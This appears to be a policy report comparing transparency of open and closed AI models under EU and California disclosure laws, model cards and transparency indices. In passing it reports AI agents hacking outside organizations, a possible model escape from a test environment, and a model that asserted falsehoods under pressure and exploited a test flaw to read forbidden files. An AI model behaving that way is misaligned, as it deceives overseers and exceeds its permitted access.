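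On the same scale, the ten omitted requirements would have been worth 40 points, compared with 48 for those the auditors scored. BLOOM led GPT-4 by 11 points, so the omitted requirements could have reversed the order or widened the gap. A large company probably has more staff for internal testing and security than a research collaboration does, but this is a guess, and the auditors had no evidence of how well either kind of developer did this work.

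Even on the 12 requirements kept, the marks reflect what developers disclosed, not what they did. Anthropic's score of 7 shows that it had published little by June 2023, not that it would have broken the law. The Act was still a draft, so no regulator could yet have used it to require documents from these companies.

However, the choice kept some requirements that suited closed developers. Google did very well on the three about deployment, but these made up only 12 of the 48 available points, compared with 20 for data and computing power.

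### What the final Act requires

The final Act, in force since August 2024, puts far less weight on public disclosure than the Parliament's draft did. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models. Only one requires developers to publish anything, a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Most of the others require developers to give information to governments or to downstream firms, which build products on the model.

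The duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for building on the model | Downstream firms | Yes | No | Yes |
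| Policy for complying with copyright law | Nobody in particular | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | The public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Mainly regulators | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers often release weights under licences that do not meet the usual open-source standard. Llama's licence, for example, requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, and it loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk.

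By default, the Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. In August 2024 eight models met this test by the estimates that Bommasani and colleagues used, including two with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Research releases are usually smaller. The largest model in Switzerland's Apertus family has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. With the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about

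6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a little under two thirds of the threshold. Regulators can also use other criteria, such as evaluation results or the number of users, so a model below the threshold can still face the extra duties.

A company with an ordinary closed model could meet all its disclosure duties by preparing complete technical documentation, giving it to regulators and business customers when they ask, and publishing only the training summary. An outside scorer would see only the summary. The makers of an open-source model may owe regulators no technical documentation, yet the scorer can read their paper, code and perhaps data. A ranking based on public documents would put the open-source developer far ahead even if both had complied fully. A more careful search would not solve the problem, because regulators must keep what they receive confidential.

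The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds little that an outsider can check. It is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, but developers don't have to publish the completed form. Companies can also sign only some of the chapters. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A scorer who awards a point for signing the Code is therefore crediting a commitment, and needs to check which chapters it covers.

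### Who has published a training summary

The training summary is the one disclosure under the Act that outsiders can compare across developers. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a six-page template with sections on general information, data sources and data processing. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the template has developers report dataset size and composition in broad ranges instead of precise figures. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer models needed a summary from the start.

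Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz built a rubric for these summaries with 242 metrics, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. Some metrics count towards a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Others count towards a usefulness grade, which covers whether people such as copyright holders can find, understand and act on the summary. Assessors leave metrics that don't apply to a model out of the calculation. One person scored each summary and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but the second person had already seen the first person's scores, so this is weaker evidence of reliability than two independent sets of marks.

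A January 2026 search for summaries from six prominent developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found none. A further search using the European Open Source AI Index found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
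| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Some of these marks depended on details of the rubric. Bielik, from an open Polish collaboration, lost points because its summary referred readers to research papers for its list of public datasets instead of including the list. Bria AI trains its image generators only on licensed data, so it had relatively few of the template's questions to answer. Microsoft hadn't labelled its Phi-4 document as the legally required summary. It answered the template's question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

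The large companies were slow to comply. In March 2026 there were still no summaries from leading developers to assess, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Enforcement began on 2 August. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39. It was published by AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work. By early December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, 64 of them graded.

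| Model | Developer | Release | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Fully open | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | Fully open | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | Open-weight | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Open-weight | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Open-weight | C | C |
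| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Open-weight | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Open-weight | D | F |

Apertus and SmolLM3 have clearly better grades than the frontier systems. Among the large companies, though, releasing the weights makes no consistent difference. Nvidia's open-weight models do somewhat better than the closed ones in the table, while DeepSeek's and Microsoft's do worse. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and closed Gemini 3 Pro have identical grades, but the assessors may have graded much the same text twice, since in August the lab criticized Google for covering the Gemma and Gemini Pro families with a single document.

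A developer's location may matter as well as its openness. Ten of the thirteen summaries graded B+ or better for transparency come from European developers, including Pleias and OpenLLM France, and none of the thirteen comes from a frontier developer. European groups may have trained their models with the Act in mind, or may know its requirements better. A developer's position can also change over time. The German company Aleph Alpha had the lowest score in the 2023 audit, but its newer model Kolibri-1 has an A+ for transparency (though only a C+ for usefulness).

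Olmo 3 appears neither among the published summaries nor among the 46 that the lab lists as missing. Its makers have released the training text, from which a researcher can learn much more than from a six-page summary, but this audit does not count that release. A ranking of open models based only on the summaries would leave out one of the most thoroughly disclosed models.

The lab also found no summary for IBM's Granite 4.2 or Writer's Palmyra X6, although IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 Transparency Index. It found none for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss either. The lab describes these findings as preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist somewhere its researchers didn't look. In August they found several companies' summaries almost by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation.

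### What the summaries leave vague

A company that publishes a summary satisfies a yes-or-no indicator on whether one exists, though the summary may tell readers little. The average grades in August were a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most developers that mentioned Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not give the version. Each version covers a different period, so without it a website owner can't tell whether the training data included their pages. The template includes a question about which sites a developer's own crawlers visited, but the AI Accountability Lab found no developer that named them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A list of sites might help settle the matter, but Anthropic's summary did not include one.

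The wording often made it hard to tell what a company had done. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content. The lab also found a summary for one version of GPT-5.6, Luna, but not for another, Sol. OpenAI might not need a separate summary if Sol is a modest variation on Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

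These problems affect more than one law or template. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

### California's two disclosure laws

California has two laws that require developers to publish documents about AI models, both in effect since 1 January 2026. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is about catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 is about training data. The laws cover such different groups of developers that the filings are hard to combine in one ranking.

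SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 16 times the estimated training compute of Apertus. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the framework must cover risk thresholds, mitigation, internal governance, outside evaluators, cybersecurity and the response to safety incidents. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish and explain the change within 30 days. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model.

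A scorer could build a rubric from these items, but it would apply only to the most heavily trained models. Apertus falls far below the threshold, so its makers have no SB 53 documents to publish. If the scorer gave such models zeros for the missing documents, the ranking would favour frontier developers only because the law applies to them. If the scorer left such models out, as Blankvoort and colleagues do with questions that don't apply, the rubric couldn't show whether open research releases score higher than frontier systems.

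Some of the SB 53 material is also not public. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers report to the state's emergency services office on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. JD Supra's *California SB 53* adds that they must describe the nature of what they removed and keep the full version for five years. An outside scorer may therefore find a gap in a framework without knowing whether the missing material is a serious safety measure or a minor detail.

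The published parts are mostly plans. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) graded the law against ten principles of AI governance and concluded that it produces "disclosure of intent" without verified compliance. This judgement of the law's design doesn't show whether any particular company follows its framework. A company that breaks the law's requirements, including those on its framework, risks penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*.

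AB 2013 covers far more developers. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) explains that the law applies to any company, individual or government agency that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians. It exempts a few kinds of system, such as those used only for security or for flying aircraft. It applies regardless of the developer's size or revenue, so a research group whose model Californians can use may owe the same kind of statement as OpenAI.

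That statement can be very general, because the law requires only a "high-level summary" of the training data and doesn't specify how detailed it should be. The law firm Davis+Gilbert says the law also sets no specific penalty, and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published statements by the deadline. The policy institute LawAI calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". xAI sued California before finding out what the state would accept, arguing that the law is unconstitutional.

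The same documents can produce different rankings depending on whether an audit scores legal compliance or detailed disclosure. If an indicator requires only a published AB 2013 statement, OpenAI gets the full point. If it requires developers to name their datasets, a general description earns nothing, while Olmo 3's makers would get the point for releasing their data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

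The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, access and test models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

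The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Some questions concerned practices that few companies describe fully in public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026).

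The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. For these developers, missing summaries are now a legal problem as well as a reason for a poor grade from the Dublin lab. The number of summaries rose from 39 in early August to 80 in early December, partly because of Chinese developers. In August the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The timing suggests that enforcement helped, although the lab also kept searching and may have found some older documents.

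In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such a case, including whether it covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Both companies had published training summaries and long system cards, so a scorer counting documents would have had no reason to mark them down for these incidents.

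The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to examine every developer closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Developers' answers to the office are confidential for now, and outside scorers have to work mainly from the public summaries.

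### Tests of behaviour

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by testing the model. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released a set of tests called COMPL-AI in 2024. They turned the broad principles behind the AI Act into technical requirements, such as resistance to manipulated prompts and freedom from bias, and chose benchmarks that score a model's answers against each one.

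Withholding information lowers a developer's score much less in this kind of assessment than in documentation-based scoring. Anyone with access to a closed model's API can run many of the tests, even if the developer has disclosed nothing about its training data. Likewise, an excellent datasheet doesn't help a research group if its model gives biased answers.

Behavioural tests may not compare open and closed models on equal terms. A closed model's interface may include filters that block harmful requests before they reach the model, whereas a tester may run an open-weight model without such filters. The closed product could then score higher even if the underlying models behaved the same way. This may be a fair result for someone choosing between the two products, but it isn't a clean comparison of the models.

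Tests also can't replace the documents that the Act requires. If a model recites a copyrighted book, that suggests the book was in its training data, but the developer may have used the book even if the model doesn't recite it. Prompting a model can't produce a complete list of the websites from which a company took its data, so a copyright holder who wants that list depends on the company to publish it.

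## What do model cards, datasheets and system cards leave out?

Nearly all popular open models now have a model card, but many cards contain little about hazards beyond general warnings. Frontier developers' system cards describe hazard tests at length but include hardly any description of the training data. For some popular open-weight models, developers explain the design in detail and write little about either data or hazards.

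### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for the sections Hugging Face recommends, using keywords such as "CO2" for the section on environmental impact.

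| Section | Share of all cards that include it | Share of the top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Of the cards with a training section, only 32.7% discussed the training data there, or about 24% of all cards (0.743 × 0.327). These sections most often covered technical settings such as the batch size.

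Limitations sections for popular models often included disclaimers. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of these sections contained a warning such as "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% across all cards. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall result for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to show how results differ between groups of people.

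In 542 of the 639 model cards with an environmental section, the text of that section came from a tool that trains a model and automatically fills in part of its card. An indicator for energy or emissions may therefore reflect which tool developers used more than how much they care about disclosure.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so writing time probably isn't the main reason so many cards have so little detail. But a card's author can only report tests that somebody has run, and running them can take far longer.

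By 2026, few popular models lacked a model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found a card for 498 (99.6%), safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%) and an acceptable-use policy for 106 (21.2%).

The measured share of models with a use policy depends on where the assessor looks. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but the Qwen cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. Counting it would raise the share from 21.2% to 40.4%.

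Chae and colleagues measured the depth of safety documentation by counting keywords from a list of AI risks published by NIST, the US standards agency. Keywords on information security appeared in the documentation of 288 models, and keywords on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards appeared in the documentation of 256. But a keyword count can't distinguish a test result from a warning. Many safety sections included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. The 75.2% figure therefore probably overstates how many cards would help someone judge a model's hazards.

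In the sample, popular models did not have deeper safety documentation than less popular ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety keywords, while Qwen's contained relatively few.

This seems to contradict the 2022 survey, which found that the top 100 cards were more complete than the rest. But Liang and colleagues compared those cards with tens of thousands of others, many for obscure models, while Chae and colleagues looked only at models that were already popular. Popularity may distinguish carefully maintained models from neglected uploads without predicting much about how complete the cards are among the top 500.

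Cards also rarely disclose whether a developer trained a model on another model's output. Chae and colleagues want a separate "safety card" to correct this omission. In a smaller sample of 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how the model works.

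### The training data of open models

People who download an open model are much less likely than they once were to get one with published training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It covers the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 models in all, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded details of each model, such as whether its training data was available.

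| Status of the training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The percentages are shares of downloads, so they don't show that individual developers became more secretive. Before late 2022, users mostly downloaded small models that classify text or convert it into numbers for searching, such as Google's BERT. Since then they have moved towards much larger models that generate text and images. Groups that compress or repackage other developers' models account for over 22% of recent downloads, and their versions may lack the original documentation. Even so, the typical "open" download in 2025 was further from a fully open release like Olmo 3 than the typical one in 2022.

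Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is an example of a prominent model with public weights and undisclosed training data. Missing data makes published benchmark scores harder to trust, since outsiders can't check whether the training text included the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of overlap made meaningless rewards appear to improve a model as much as correct ones. They released their data partly so that researchers could rule out such errors. Testers can still write new questions and see how a model with undisclosed data does, so Liesenfeld (2025), of the European Open Source AI Index, went too far in arguing that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible".

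### Where developers publish datasheets

Soon after Gebru and colleagues circulated their proposal in 2018, academic researchers began to release datasets with datasheets. Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM began piloting datasheets inside their product teams. But a company gets no points from an outside scorer for a datasheet it keeps internal.

Hugging Face encourages a "dataset card", which covers some of the same topics as a datasheet. Of the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023, only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any content. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed those cards. *SIEVE* (2025), a proposal for certifying code datasets, reports that the documented datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. As with models in 2022, most of the undocumented datasets had few users.

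Documentation is more common where a publisher asks for it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021 and encourages authors to use datasheets or similar formats. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from this track with papers in scientific data journals. Authors discussed the limits on generalizing from their data in 65.08% of the NeurIPS papers and 8.14% of the journal papers. They discussed social concerns in 58.36% and 12.35%, respectively. The conference's encouragement may explain part of the difference, but the papers also come from different fields, and some data, such as rock samples, may raise few social concerns.

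In 2025 NeurIPS went further and required structured metadata, a description of the dataset that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that over 700,000 datasets now use the standard format, Croissant. *Croissant Baker* (2026) retrieved a Croissant file for 426 (85.7%) of the 497 papers accepted to the 2025 track. It succeeded for 152 of the 165 papers on language but only 6 of the 16 on reinforcement learning, perhaps because researchers in that field often share simulated environments instead of data files.

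However, a Croissant file is not a datasheet. The questions about responsible use are in an extension to the format, and *CroissantMiner* describes a critical gap in how much of the metadata authors fill in. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) similarly criticizes the NeurIPS rules, saying they mainly emphasize descriptive information. It adds that LREC, a conference on language resources, had not yet required even structured metadata.

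These surveys cover only datasets that somebody chose to share. Frontier developers keep most of their training data private, and the nearest thing to a public datasheet for it is the summary that the EU's AI Act requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and contains much more than the single sentence in the system card. For example, it discloses that OpenAI may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data.

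The summary would still leave many of a datasheet's questions unanswered. OpenAI puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top range in the EU's template, which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. Asked which website domains it crawled, it lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources". Asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, it ticks "other" rather than "yes" or "no". It says that experienced professionals created some of the data, but not how many took part or what they earned.

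OpenAI's dates for its web crawling, roughly March 2013 to May 2026, are particularly hard to interpret because the company was founded only in 2015. They may include pages that another organization had archived earlier, but OpenAI does not explain them in the summary. A datasheet would have cleared this up because it records who collected the data as well as when.

### Three releases compared

The complaint about documentation-based scores often assumes that research groups document how they built a model, while frontier developers document what it might do. The table below tests this by comparing the developers' main documents for a fully open model (the Olmo 3 paper), a popular open-weight model (the technical report *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) and a frontier system (Anthropic's system card of September 2026).

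| Field | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full text released | Over 32 trillion tokens; types of content listed, but no sources named | One paragraph on a proprietary mix |
| Computing power | 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days | Parameter and token counts, which allow an estimate | No section on it |
| Code and methods | Code for data processing, training and evaluation | Detailed methods and settings | Short general description |
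| Hazard tests | No hazard category in the headline results | No section on hazards | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, manipulation, alignment and more |
| Safeguards | None among the listed parts of the release | No section on safeguards | Filters for high-risk requests, with results of attempts to bypass them |
| Outside testing | Own tests, which anyone can rerun with the released code | Own tests and a survey of 85 staff | Mostly own tests, with some by outside groups |

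Olmo 3 and the Claude models fit the pattern well. Ettinger and colleagues explain how they calculated a training cost of $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter model. They multiplied the 56 days by the number of chips and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and included the time lost to crashes. Anthropic gives no such figures. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

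DeepSeek-V4 fits less well, because DeepSeek documents its methods far better than its data. Its report gives learning rates, batch sizes and the network's exact dimensions. It also describes two techniques that kept training stable, though DeepSeek acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why they work. The section on data names no dataset or website.

DeepSeek's technical details are useful even to people who care mainly about risk. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives

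6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The estimate leaves out later training stages and is too rough to show which side of the threshold the model falls on. But it does show that a regulator should look more closely, and nobody could make the same calculation from Anthropic's system card.

The evaluations in DeepSeek's report are about what the model does well, such as mathematics, coding and Chinese writing. In the staff survey, 52% of respondents considered the model ready to be their main coding tool. DeepSeek may have tested for hazards without including the results in the report.

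Anthropic's card, by contrast, contains several results that reflect badly on the model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The company also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, so readers depend on its account of how they went.

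Judging a model's safety can also require knowing how the developer built it. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes part of the improvement to the composition of the pre-training data. Outsiders can't examine that explanation because OpenAI discloses so little about what the data contained. Even a long list of hazard tests may not show why a model behaved as it did, or whether the next model will behave the same way.

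The division between the two kinds of disclosure also depends on the company. In the survey by Chae and colleagues, the cards for Meta's and Google's open-weight models had more safety keywords than most. Both companies have experience documenting hazards, and they seem to carry the habit over to their open-weight models.

### Missing and late documents

Some developers release a model without the usual documents, or publish them only after people have started using it. In spring 2025, for example, Meta published only a model card for Llama 4, with no technical report. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card in April.

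A more recent case is Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its launch post, Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July 2026 and left further details of the architecture, training and evaluations to a later technical report. NVIDIA offers the model on its own platform, with a separate card that lists the training data's size, collection method and labelling method as "undisclosed". The card also notes that the original model card does not disclose the datasets or these methods. A company that distributes someone else's model can fill in every field of a template without having the information the template asks for.

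Documentation is especially patchy for models that generate images and video. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public cards of 14 widely used generators for information on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Of the rest, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and CSAM. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one technical report covering any model in the popular FLUX family of image generators.

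The four generators without cards are commercial products, and Midjourney's is closed. This is evidence against the idea that companies document hazards because they keep their models closed. Long hazard reports come mainly from a few frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and mostly cover their leading general-purpose models.

Late documents cause a different problem for scorers. An assessor who graded Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks would have found no model card, but an assessor in May would have found one and might have given the model full marks. Neither score would show that people had used the model for weeks without the card. A rubric could record the delay by comparing each document's date with the release date. OpenAI would do well on this measure for GPT-6 Astra, whose training summary is dated 2 September 2026, a day before the model went on sale in the EU.

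## Which design choices in a rubric change the ranking?

Open and closed developers publish different kinds of information, so a rubric's design can raise or lower either group's ranking even when the documents stay the same. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored xAI's Grok 3 at 14 out of 100, while the AI Transparency Atlas, published by Mamirov and colleagues in the same month, scored it at about 75. The weights explain little of that gap. The rules for what counts as evidence and how much detail earns a point probably matter more.

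### One disclosure, several points

Releasing the weights directly earns a developer only one point in the 2025 Index, but it makes several other points easy to get. Anyone who downloads a model can work out its size and architecture from the files, so the developer has little reason to keep them secret. The Index's four "model information" indicators cover a model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, the models it derives from, and the time and computing power it needs for a standard task.

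Wan and colleagues gave all five open developers at least three of these four points, while six of the eight closed developers got none. The open developers averaged 80% and the closed ones 12.5%. Only five companies described their architecture in detail and, judging by the topic scores, they were the five with open weights.

Publishing the training data would have a similar effect. Five indicators cover the data's size, its languages, its subject areas, outside access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. A developer that releases the whole dataset satisfies the access indicator and gives readers most of what they need for the other four. IBM was the only company to earn all five points in 2025, and eight companies earned none. Publishing the code and prompts used for testing can earn up to three more points, because the Index has separate indicators for reproducible tests of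 capabilities, risks and safeguards.

Awarding several points for related disclosures isn't necessarily unfair, since a developer that releases its weights does disclose the architecture. But the rubric's designer decides whether that disclosure is worth one point or four.

Clusters of indicators favour open developers only if closed ones can't earn the same points another way. The Index team told the research group EleutherAI that six indicators in the 2023 edition rewarded releasing weights, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. In its critique of that edition, EleutherAI checked the published scores and found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six with its weights closed.

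A yes-or-no indicator also limits how much a developer can gain by being thorough. The 2025 indicator on public datasets covers only the five largest sources, so a company that names those five gets the same point as a research group that releases every document it used.

The limit applies to safety information too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical hazards for Claude 4 Opus, with results for human and AI comparison groups. A company that published only one such evaluation could score as well as Anthropic on an indicator for whether a developer publishes a risk evaluation.

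### Several indicators on one topic

Every indicator in the Index is worth one point, so a topic's weight is the number of indicators it has. For example, 12 indicators cover how a developer acquired its data and 5 cover the data's properties. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for acquisition and none of the 5 for properties. It explained at length where its data came from but did not say how much there was, although it had disclosed a figure of 1.2 trillion tokens for its previous flagship model.

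AI21 Labs has 11 of the 17 points on acquisition and properties, or 65%. If the designers had written 5 indicators on acquisition and 12 on properties, and AI21 Labs had kept its percentage on each topic, it would have scored about 4.6 of 17, or 27%.

Some indicators also build on one another. Four of them cover safeguards added during post-training, and each is harder to satisfy than the one before:

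| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Lists the safeguards | 8 |
| Matches the safeguards to specific risks | 5 |
| Reports how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Publishes code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |

A company that publishes no list can hardly earn the later points, so it may lose several points for one omission. EleutherAI objected to groups of indicators like this in the 2023 edition. One indicator covered whether outsiders could query the training data and another covered whether they could access it directly, which EleutherAI saw as two levels of a single answer. It estimated that the Index counted common elements of machine learning research anywhere from one to about six or seven times each.

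Indicators that every company passes or every company fails don't change the ranking. All 13 companies got points for publishing terms of use and a change log, and none got the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Adding more indicators like the change log will raise every score, which can make developers look more transparent without helping a reader see which of two developers is more transparent.

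### Silence and questions that do not apply

A developer that says nothing on a topic usually gets a zero, even if there was nothing to disclose. One 2023 indicator required a summary of the government inquiries a developer had received about its model. As EleutherAI pointed out, a developer that had received no inquiries still scored zero unless it said so.

The critics also counted over ten questions that assumed a developer was storing or selling its users' data. BLOOMZ was a downloadable model with no commercial service, yet it lost points on seven of them. The Index team replied that it would award points to a developer that said it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might later criticize.

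In 2024, when developers wrote their own reports, several companies gained points on data labour by stating that they had used no human labour to create training data. Readers learned something from these statements, but the companies' scores rose without any change in how they built their models.

The 2025 rules also distinguish between reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, which earns no points. A company whose contract with a supplier forbids disclosure generally gets the point if it explains the obligation. Wan and colleagues introduced this rule after talking to companies, and it is fair to those that depend on others for information. But in both cases, a reader who wants to know how much energy a training run used still can't find out.

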